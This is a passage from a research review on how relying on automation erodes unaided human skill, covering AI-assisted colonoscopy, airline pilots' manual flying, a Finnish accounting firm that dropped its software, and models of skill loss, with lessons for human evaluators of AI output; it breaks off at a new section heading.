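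The counts in the reply support them on the adenomas. Among equal numbers of patients, endoscopists found 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, a very small difference. The published percentages seem to be shares of all lesions found, since 31 cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%, not 1.8%. CADe adds many small lesions to the total, so the share of serious ones falls even if endoscopists find just as many of them. The difference in cancers, 31 without CADe and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. Chance alone would split 47 cancers that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

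Henry and East's objection is about CADe's effect while it is on. It gives no reason to think that endoscopists lost unaided skill, since they did at least as well on serious lesions without the software. But the reply creates a problem for the study's main conclusion. If the ordinary rooms received sicker patients for unmeasured reasons, those patients may also have had more adenomas, and the unaided detection rate would then overstate the endoscopists' skill.

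### Why these results need not contradict the Polish one

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent. Their results appear to conflict, but the studies tested different things.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work measured | On AI-free days, with AI in use on other days | After removal of the AI | In rooms without AI, with AI in use in other rooms |
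| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
| Time covered | Six months | About ten months from first phase to last, on average, for experienced endoscopists | Three years |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | No significant change | No decline on the running score |

Pedersen and colleagues prefer timing as the explanation for the different results. The Polish endoscopists still had the AI on other days, which could maintain a habit of waiting for its marker, while the Norwegian endoscopists knew that the software had been removed. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the last phase came on average about four months after the phase with CADe, which leaves plenty of time for a habit to fade. The published result is a single rate for the whole last phase, so a dip in the first days or weeks could be averaged out by months of normal work.

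The amount of exposure does not explain the difference. The six experienced Norwegian endoscopists each did about 181 colonoscopies with CADe, compared with roughly 39 in the Polish data, so they should have lost more skill if every assisted procedure eroded it. But they may not have relied on the software much, and endoscopists who ignore its markers have little chance to become dependent on them. The software did not raise their detection rate even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may be averse to such tools. Some endoscopists found the alert sound especially disturbing.

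The choice of measure could also hide a loss. In the Japanese data, CADe raised ADR by eight points but did not improve detection of advanced adenomas, so it mostly helped detect less serious growths. Endoscopists who came to rely on the software would probably start missing those same growths, many of which are too small to be included in the Norwegian measure. The Polish figures are consistent with this, since the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy held steady while ADR fell. However, the Norwegian measure was sensitive enough to show a large gain for the inexperienced group.

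The lower end of the Norwegian interval for experienced endoscopists is an odds ratio of 0.76, which corresponds to a fall of about five percentage points from a starting rate of 28.3%. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so any true value between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both studies. An odds ratio of 0.8, for example, would mean a loss of about four points. Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial to detect a five-point improvement, and a trial of that size cannot rule out a modest decline. The two estimates still differ, however. By a rough calculation, if the real effect were identical in both countries, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in fourteen.

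Learning during the studies could also have made up for a loss of skill, mainly among the Japanese endoscopists and the inexperienced Norwegians, whose first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Neither study had a comparison group without CADe that would have shown this. Pedersen and colleagues raise the problem about both their own trial and the Japanese study.

Learning during the studies could have hidden a loss of skill, but it is uncertain how much learning there was. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees' ADR stayed flat after their first 300 colonoscopies, and in their own data detection did not vary significantly with the time since an endoscopist's first colonoscopy in the trial. In Japan the high detectors seem to have kept improving for three years, which could have hidden a larger loss.

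The Japanese study is the harder of the two to reconcile with the Polish result. Okumura and colleagues confirm in their reply that endoscopists performed colonoscopies both with and without AI throughout, so they were in much the same position as the Polish endoscopists on their AI-free days. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker should have lowered detection in the rooms without AI. Perhaps it did, but the drop was too small and early for the running score to detect. Or the habit may never have formed, and the fall in Poland may have come largely from the change in patients when the screening programme stopped.

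The second possibility looks more likely than it did on the Polish evidence alone. A large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is now hard to believe, because some trace of it should have appeared in both the Norwegian and Japanese studies. A loss of a few points, or one that appears only while people alternate between working with and without AI, is still quite possible.

In their reply, Okumura and colleagues list a retrospective study by Takasu, Kogure and colleagues (2025), *Impact of introducing artificial intelligence on colonoscopy*, among recent work on deskilling. They consider the periods, populations and methods of these studies too varied to support a definite conclusion.

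### Judging polyps instead of finding them

Endoscopists also have to decide what kind of polyp they are looking at, a task called optical diagnosis, and software can help with this too. In *UPSKILLING OF OPTICAL DIAGNOSIS PERFORMANCE OVER TIME WITH COMPUTER ASSISTED DIAGNOSIS USE*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) followed 30 endoscopists at a Montreal hospital from January 2021 to July 2025 and compared their diagnoses of 2,855 polyps with the laboratory's. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 3.4% a month with the software's help and by 1.1% a month without it, though the rise without it was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.3% to 2.5%).

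Oleksiw and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the software teaches endoscopists to judge polyps better. That doesn't follow, because the endoscopists may only have become better at working with the software. If they were learning something they could use on their own, their unaided judgments should also have improved, and the evidence for that is weak.

Unaided accuracy did not fall over four and a half years, which is mildly reassuring about deskilling. But the unaided figures include verdicts from the 12 of 30 endoscopists who never used the software, and steady accuracy among them could dilute a decline among the users. The task also differs from detection, because the endoscopist already has the polyp in view and only has to judge it, much as an evaluator weighs an objection that a critique model has already generated.

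### Endoscopists who trained with the AI

One concern is that people who learn colonoscopy with CADe from the start may never develop the skill of detecting lesions unaided. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite at a Polish centre. They studied six new endoscopists, three trained with CADe and three without, who had each completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. They compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist performed without AI after training.

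The three who had trained with CADe had an unaided ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others (95% interval for the difference 2.9 to 7.6 points). They also found sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the others. Their withdrawals took about a minute longer, although withdrawal time was missing for more than a third of the colonoscopies. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned to inspect the bowel thoroughly from the software's frequent alerts, including the false ones, and kept the habit.

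With only three endoscopists in each group, the comparison is weak evidence for this appealing idea, which would mean that an assistant that is often wrong can be a good teacher. The confidence interval was calculated as if each of the 6,000 patients were a separate test of the training method, when it should account for how much endoscopists differ from one another. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If new endoscopists typically vary by five percentage points around their average, two groups of three would often end up four points apart by chance. The trainees were also not randomly assigned to their groups, and they had different mentors. There were no records of their ADRs during training, so we can't tell whether the better group was better all along.

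The inexperienced Norwegians had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used CADe, and they showed no such lasting benefit. Perhaps CADe shapes how someone searches only if they use it from the very beginning. The Polish gap is at least as likely to reflect who the six people were.

Randomised trials could settle whether using AI weakens unaided detection, but so far they have only compared detection with and without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined the five eligible trials found in a search up to the end of May 2026, with 3,158 patients in total. Trainees and less experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 46.2% of patients with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 38.2% without it. None of the five trials tested the endoscopists in a later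 period without AI.

Altal and colleagues say the most important question these trials leave unanswered is how such training affects later independent work. They propose trials that allocate CADe during training and then measure unaided ADR, withdrawal technique and reactions to false alarms in an AI-free period fixed in advance. Such a trial would have to randomise trainees, not just patients, to keep the comparison group unexposed.

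## Airline pilots and the skills that automation leaves unpractised

The endoscopists in these studies had used CADe for a few years at most, whereas airline pilots have flown with autopilots for decades. Researchers can also control the tests more tightly than in colonoscopy, because a simulator lets them switch the automation off or make an instrument fail without putting anyone at risk. But most researchers tested pilots only once, so they learned more about how well pilots perform without automation than about why.

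### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem, mainly about industrial plants but with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong already, so the operator needs more skill than in routine operation, but automation has removed the routine work that maintained that skill. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner, overcorrecting and then struggling to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control.

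Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would never acquire. In this report's terms, the first generation risks deskilling, while later generations risk unformed skill.

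Bainbridge also doubted that people could do the monitoring. Research on vigilance had found that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. The operator must also judge whether the automatic system is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. An evaluator is in much the same position when checking a critique model that finds more errors than the evaluator does.

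She proposed a short spell of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Her argument was based on reasoning, with little data, but later simulator studies tested parts of it.

### Hand control, navigation and failed instruments

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteers, all working Boeing 747-400 pilots, in a NASA simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 hours of flight time. In a session of about five hours, each flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoning a landing and climbing away) with different amounts of automation. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

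The pilots' hand-flying skills held up well, though Casner and colleagues describe them as a little rusty. Only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. With both off during the arrival, the pilots went off course on one of 48 assignments. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant.

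The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which normally guides the aircraft along a stored route, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, a skill none of them had kept up. All but one could still tune the equipment, but only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on the chart. The pilots seemed to remember how to work the radios but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating that mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

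The last set of tasks comes closest to error detection. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. Other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings during the first two, but in the third every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
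| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| False airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots, who had spent most of their careers with automated help, noticed 47 of the 48 faults. This is reassuring, but it may slightly overstate their ability to detect faults unaided. Casner and colleagues do not report how soon each pilot spoke up, and a pilot who followed the faulty altimeter far enough triggered a separate altitude alert. Some may have realised that something was wrong only after that alert.

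Pilots who noticed a fault often failed to deal with it. Seven of the eleven who compared the altimeter with the others still strayed from their altitude, as did all five who made no comparison. When the airspeed reading was false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

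These results don't prove that automation caused the weaknesses, because the study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Pilots of the 1970s might have made some of the same mistakes. The best clue about cause comes from interrupting the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that pilots lose their navigation skills if they stop following what the computer is doing. But an inattentive person might both daydream more and navigate worse without having lost any skill, and with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anything from slight to very strong.

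An older experiment that Casner and colleagues cite is better evidence that manual and cognitive skills fade at different rates. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Unlike those pilots, airline pilots keep watching the automation do the work, which may preserve some of the skill.

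### Recent practice and precise flying

If lack of practice weakens manual skill, pilots who land often should fly more precisely than those who seldom do. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested this with 126 pilots from a European airline. The airline picked them at random, which avoided a sample of confident volunteers. Each flew an approach to Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind and low cloud, without the autopilot or flight director. The pilots had to follow two radio beams to the runway, one for left-right position and one for the angle of descent, and the researchers measured how far they strayed.

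*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights, describes the four groups. All figures except the number of pilots are averages.

| Group | Pilots | Age | Years since flight school | Total flight hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 6 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
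| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted precision better than any other factor. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. The make-up of the groups supports this, because short-haul captains were older than long-haul first officers and had left flight school earlier, but had made about seven times as many landings in the past month. If age or time since training were the main cause, precision would have differed mostly between captains and first officers rather than between short-haul and long-haul pilots.

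*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and probably overlapping study, compared the two most different groups, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Seven of the 27 captains strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers. Chance could produce a gap like that about 7% of the time, but the captains' typical error was also more than twice as large on both beams, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

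This seems to conflict with the finding that hand control survives well because the two studies used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a guidance needle at the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann used a much larger sample and measured fine precision, which a pilot can lose long before losing the ability to land the aircraft.

### Why the group comparisons leave the cause open

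The long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which weighs more than four times as much as the A320 that the short-haul pilots flew. The weight difference may not matter much, because Airbus designed the two to handle alike and the heavier aircraft's inertia may even help in gusty wind. Having the same pilots fly both aircraft would have tested this, but no pilot in these studies did.

A more basic problem with treating the result as evidence about automation is that both fleets were highly automated, and the obvious difference between them was how often their pilots landed. A long-haul pilot would make few landings even in an aircraft with no autopilot. *Flying the Needles* claims in its subtitle that automation erodes flying skills, but its comparison supports the narrower conclusion that pilots who get less practice fly less precisely. A 1995 study by Veillette, which Haslbeck, Kirchner and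 colleagues describe, did compare pilots by their experience of automation and found larger deviations among those accustomed to it, but those groups may also have differed in other ways.

Some of the gap between long-haul and short-haul pilots may reflect flying style. *Stirring the Pot*, by Haslbeck and colleagues, distinguishes pilots who keep correcting towards the centre of the beam from those who hold a smooth path slightly to one side. On the left-right beam, long-haul pilots used the smooth style in 46.8% of cases and short-haul pilots in 34.8%. The researchers had asked for the smallest possible deviations, so the long-haul pilots may have failed to adjust a habit, much as the Polish endoscopists may have searched less carefully on days without AI.

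A single test also cannot show that any particular pilot got worse. The airline in these studies typically moved its pilots from short-haul to long-haul flying as their careers advanced. It could therefore test them before the move and a year after, alongside colleagues who stayed on short-haul routes.

### How regulators responded

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted without waiting for such a study. In January 2013 it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually, both in training and on ordinary flights. Later that year it published a training rule that added simulator exercises in manual flying, including departures, arrivals and the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the failure that had given Casner's pilots so much trouble. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

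The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports on visits to nine randomly selected airlines. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. None of the initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually. One pilot who evaluated candidates for the FAA told the auditors that most switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this. The FAA had not determined whether its alert had led to more manual flying.

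Pilots' opinions of their own skill are a poor substitute for such data. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The auditors report that average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. Yet 80% of the pilots had said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and they rated their skill higher than their flying justified.

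The United States also requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days, which Gan and Gan cite as an example of a practice floor, or minimum amount of recent practice. The long-haul first officers in the Munich study averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days. This is well above the US minimum, but they still belonged to the less precise fleet. A practice floor may prevent complete neglect without keeping a skill at its best, and three landings do little for a pilot's ability to recognise a failed instrument.

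Newer guidance gives more weight to cognitive skills. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is advisory, encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals, and potentially entire flights, by hand. It notes that many compulsory manual exercises are so familiar that they may not reveal a pilot's true skill, and recommends adding unexpected scenarios. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is sensible, since none of the studies described here established how much practice is enough.

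European regulators are more cautious about pilots practising manual flying with passengers on board. In a non-binding bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise and to monitor flight data for any effect of manual flying on precision. EASA reports that airline policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

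Flight-data monitoring is supposed to make manual flying practice safe, but it can also discourage it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of just over 20 airlines by Sunjoo Advani, who runs an aviation consultancy. Some respondents said that pilots avoided manual flying because they feared a deviation would show up in the monitoring data. Less experienced pilots practised least. About 30% of the airlines admitted that they had limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. The survey was small and relied on what managers chose to report, so its percentages are rough. Still, fear of monitoring is a plausible obstacle to practice, and a rule encouraging practice would not remove it.

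There is little evidence that these measures improved pilots' skills. The auditors found that the FAA had not measured the effect of its alert, and EASA's bulletin, which updates one from 2013, gives no figures on whether manual flying has got better or worse since. Because policies differ across Europe, researchers could give the same surprise simulator test to pilots from airlines that encourage manual flying and airlines that forbid it, ideally before and after a change of policy.

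### Lessons for judging text and code

The most useful finding for AI oversight is that when instruments failed, Casner's pilots nearly always sensed that something was wrong but often did not check it or avoid the consequences. An evaluator could similarly feel that a summary is slightly off and approve it without opening the source. A test of unaided skill should therefore record whether evaluators can locate and confirm an error, as well as whether they suspect one. It should also include unfamiliar kinds of error, since practice on a few known failures did not seem to help the pilots with new ones.

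The reassuring finding about hand control probably does not apply to judging a proof or a program, which has no real equivalent of steering an aircraft. Judging a proof or a program depends on keeping track of an argument, remembering what should come next and noticing when something does not fit. These skills are closer to the navigation tasks that gave the pilots trouble.

Pilots have protections that evaluators generally lack. They must pass regular simulator checks, and those in the Munich study had four simulator sessions a year. They also have an agreed standard of correct performance, which is to keep the aircraft within set limits. Experts can disagree about whether an argument is misleading or a piece of code is safe, so an evaluator's decline would be harder to define and easier to miss. A pilot who follows a faulty altimeter also soon gets an alert or sees conflicting readings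 on other instruments. An evaluator who approves a false claim may never find out, and so has less chance to learn from the mistake.

Evaluators have an advantage over pilots because they usually have more time. A pilot must keep flying while working out what has failed, and according to Bainbridge, a person who takes over suddenly has to act before understanding the situation. An evaluator who loses access to a critique model can usually stop and reread the answer from the beginning, unless answers are arriving faster than anyone can read them.

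## An accounting firm that lost its automated software

Accountants have more time than pilots to check their work, but extra time helps little if they no longer know what to look for. In 2015 a Finnish firm withdrew software that had handled a difficult part of its accounting for years. The firm's accountants then left out a required adjustment without noticing. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and analysed it at greater length in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

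### What the software did and why the firm removed it

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has almost 1,000 employees and does accounting for other companies. Part of that work is fixed-asset accounting, which spreads the cost of buildings, vehicles and machinery over the years in which a company uses them. A Finnish company's accounts and its tax return can show different amounts of depreciation for the same asset. If a machine costs €100,000, and the company deducts €10,000 in its accounts in the first year but €25,000 on its tax return, the accountant must record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward. Otherwise, the mismatch grows from year to year and becomes hard to trace.

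AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. They entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and filled in a copy of the tax form, with ready-made answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its developer updated it whenever the law changed. The program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, as Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* Sue, an experienced accountant (all names are pseudonyms), recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

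The program rarely failed, but senior managers dropped it because they wanted all the firm's accounting in one standard system. The system they chose had no specific functions for fixed assets, and the managers did not realise how much the old program had done. The accountants asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not give a full list because they had never needed to know everything the program did. One accountant remembered people describing the allocation of differences as a "luxury feature" that the firm could do without.

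Accounts differ on how long the firm had used the program. In 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote that it was more than a decade, starting in 2005, and Scientific American repeats that figure. The researchers' 2023 analysis gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. Seven is more likely to be right, because the team leader who managed the program's introduction had only just joined the firm, and in late 2016 he had been there for nine years.

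### What the accountants could no longer do

Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences. Amy, another accountant, said they had not known that the program did this, or that it needed to be done. The accountants also struggled to calculate depreciation in complex cases and to find the right figures for the tax forms. AccComp had to pay the program's developer to trace the missing differences and produce correct reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

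The accountants had failed at detecting errors as well as at calculation. A wrong number may look odd to a careful reader, but noticing a missing entry requires knowing what a complete set of accounts contains. The program had made that knowledge unnecessary. Someone checking a proof for a missing step needs the same kind of knowledge.

Recovery was slow. The accountants studied tax law and the old program's manual, and they worked backwards from its past reports to learn how it had calculated its figures. AccComp ran workshops on example cases, sent staff to Chamber of Commerce courses and made attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so that colleagues could use what they had relearned. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a clear upward trend in the accountants' skills by mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the program, but give no date for a full recovery.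 AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive work again, so good results after that would not necessarily mean that the accountants had regained all their unaided skill.

The accountants took a long time to relearn the work, which suggests that they lacked knowledge and had not merely stopped making an effort. The Polish endoscopists might have recovered as soon as they searched more carefully, but an accountant who does not know that an adjustment exists cannot notice that it is missing by concentrating harder.

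### How good the evidence is

The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020 and collected 11 online documents. They had set out to study automation in accounting generally and learned of the problem by chance, when three accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the program. By then AccComp had already removed it, so the researchers had to reconstruct the earlier years from people's memories, and they did not test anyone's skill before or after the removal.

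Only four employees had experienced the problem first-hand, and not all of them had lost a skill. According to the 2018 paper, one accountant had never done this work before the program arrived, so she had no manual skill to lose. Her quotations match those of Amy in the later analysis. Mary, who joined around the time the program was introduced or later, knew the standard cases but never learned the finer points. For both, much of the problem was skill they had never learned. Sue is the clearest example of deskilling, because she had extensive experience of fixed-asset accounting before the program took it over. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "skill erosion" for both losing a skill and never learning it, which makes the case look like stronger evidence of forgetting than it is.

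The case also became known because something had gone wrong. The researchers would have had little reason to investigate a firm whose accountants coped well after losing similar software. AccComp shows that a serious loss of ability can happen in skilled office work, but not how often.

### The proposed feedback loop

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a model borrowed from the management writer Peter Senge, who described how people "shift the burden" of a problem to a quick fix. Accountants can make a difficult task easier by practising it or by handing it to a program. Practice takes a long time to pay off, whereas the program helps at once. The model then runs in a circle:

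1. The work is difficult and tedious, so accountants rely on the program.
2. The program keeps getting things right, so they stop worrying about it.
3. They become less engaged. They stop following the calculations, keeping up with tax law and checking the finished reports.
4. Their understanding fades, or never develops.
5. Doing the work by hand would now be harder than before, so they rely on the program even more.

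The interviews support the middle of this chain well. Amy stopped paying attention in training sessions because the program would apply any new rules for her. Mary copied its prepared answers into her replies to the tax office. Accountants sent reports they had not examined, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

The last step, which turns the chain into a loop, has the least support. The accountants did not do the work by hand while the program was running, so they could not have noticed that it had become harder. Their reliance may also have been nearly complete early on, with little room to grow. If so, a simpler explanation would be enough: the program took over the work, practice stopped and skill declined. The best sign of a loop is that the struggling accountants pleaded with managers to restore the automatic functions after they were removed. But they might have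 wanted them back even if they had kept their skills, because the manual work was slow and unpleasant.

The difference matters for prevention. A fixed amount of practice should protect people if lack of practice is the only cause. But if weaker understanding also makes people rely more on the tool, a small early loss could grow, and stepping in early would be important.

### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

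Before the firm had the program, its accountants regularly had to deal with the tax office about errors and unclear items in their reports. The program nearly ended these exchanges, which pleased everyone but also removed a regular test of whether the accountants understood their own reports. The program could display the reasoning behind its figures, but the accountants seldom looked at it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may even have encouraged reliance, because people felt they could always find an explanation if they needed one.

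Managers saw only the benefits, which were saved time, correct reports and satisfied clients. AccComp's one precaution was to appoint an accountant as "key user" to attend outside training and pass on what they learned. The training was optional for everyone else, and no one assessed their skills. The researchers describe this as a second loop at the level of the firm. Reliance improves results, good results make managers complacent, and complacent managers do not insist on training, so staff become even less engaged.

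Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, says in Athow's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact* (2025) that the system was in a way "too perfect". A less reliable program would have forced the accountants to step in occasionally, giving them practice and showing managers what the accountants could still do. Bainbridge made the same point about highly reliable plants, and *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) includes it in a mathematical model of how much a firm invests in its workers' skill.

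### How an organisation loses a skill

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything. Experts leave, and their replacements learn to run the software rather than to do the task themselves. At AccComp, the key user was unhappy about the decision to drop the program and resigned soon afterwards. The firm had concentrated its knowledge in that person, so it lost much of that knowledge just when everyone else needed it. A study that tested the same accountants before and after would have missed both this loss and the skills that newer colleagues never acquired.

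Carol, who headed the unit, was still highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting and was shocked when one of her accountants could explain a figure only by saying that it came from the program's report. But her expertise was evidently not enough to keep the omission out of clients' accounts. The people doing the work could not check it or teach one another, so the firm turned to the developer whose product it had just dropped. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that such dependence gives a supplier more bargaining power. It also makes it harder for the customer to judge the supplier's work.

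Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations*, re-examined the case as a problem of managing knowledge shared between people and software. On this view, when AccComp's managers replaced the software, they also discarded part of what the firm knew without realizing it. Carol later changed how her team worked so that members would solve problems among themselves and go to the team leader only as a last resort.

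### Later tests and rival accounts

The researchers checked their model by explaining it to four practitioners at two other accounting firms and asking whether it was clear, important and useful. The practitioners said that it was. This shows that people in the field find the description believable, but it is weak evidence about causes, because people who have just heard a plausible explanation can easily fit their own experience to it.

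Researchers have since put similar loops into mathematical form. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, imagine a population in which each person works either alone or with AI and tends to copy whoever is doing better. Lambiotte (2026) develops the idea in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. In his version a person's unaided skill, *s*, lies between 0 and 1 and changes at these rates:

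working alone: ds/dt = λ_H (1 − s)

relying on AI: ds/dt = −λ_A s

Practice therefore moves skill towards 1 at a speed set by λ_H, and reliance moves it towards 0 at a speed set by λ_A. Working alone is worth *s*, and working with AI is worth *b* − *cx*, where *b* is the benefit of the AI, *x* is the share of people using it and *c* is a penalty that reflects people producing similar work.

Frigerio and colleagues find that a population can get stuck in heavy AI use only if the effect of skill loss outweighs that penalty. In their main example, where an expert's unaided work is worth 1, people switch to AI in large numbers once its benefit passes about 0.93, but they do not switch back until it has fallen to about 0.33. Lambiotte leaves out the penalty and finds that the level at which people switch back depends on how fast they relearn, not on how fast they forget. In one comparison, doubling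 the speed of relearning raises that level from 0.32 to 0.49, so people give up the AI sooner as its benefit declines.

Correct tax reports should look alike, so the penalty for similar work hardly applies to them, and accounting would lack the check on AI use that Frigerio and colleagues describe. AccComp escaped the loop because its managers ordered the program removed, and its accountants then had to relearn the work. In these models, the loop could trap people under certain assumptions. The models don't test whether this happens, because they are built on the assumption that reliance erodes skill.

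Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) argue in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning* that AI's effect on skill depends on whether people verify its output. People keep learning when they question an answer and work out why it is wrong, but not when they just accept it. This is close to the accounting model, in which inattention causes the decline, but it makes the decline seem less inevitable. Varone and colleagues offer propositions for others to test. Their account would be reassuring for evaluators, whose whole job is verification, except that critique models take over part of that job.

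In interviews reported in *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, some knowledge workers who used generative AI felt they had lost skills, while others noticed little change, often because they used it selectively and critically. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, while confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%. One would expect this pattern from a loop, but confidence is not a measure of skill, and some respondents may simply have become more realistic.

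Le and Kunz question whether trust leads to carelessness. In *When Humans Stop Thinking* (2026), they report six experiments with more than 1,300 participants on why employees skip checking AI-generated content. People skipped it mainly because they did not feel accountable for checking, rather than because they were overconfident in the AI or lacked technical skill. AccComp's accountants were legally accountable and stopped checking anyway, so formal responsibility may have little effect if nobody asks to see the checks. Years of using almost faultless software may also create a kind of trust that a short experiment cannot reproduce.

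To test the loop itself, researchers would have to follow the same accountants for years. They could switch the software off once a year, give the accountants a client file with planted omissions, and record how closely each had been checking the program's reports. If the loop is real, those who check least should lose the most skill by the following year, and those who lose the most should then check even less.

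## Experiments that remove an AI assistant after short use

Following accountants for years would be slow and expensive, and several research teams have run much quicker experiments. They give an AI assistant to a random half of their participants, then take it away and test everyone on the same problems. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the workplace cases, where patients or working conditions could have changed along with the technology. But most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and many participants had little skill to lose.

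### Fractions and reading passages

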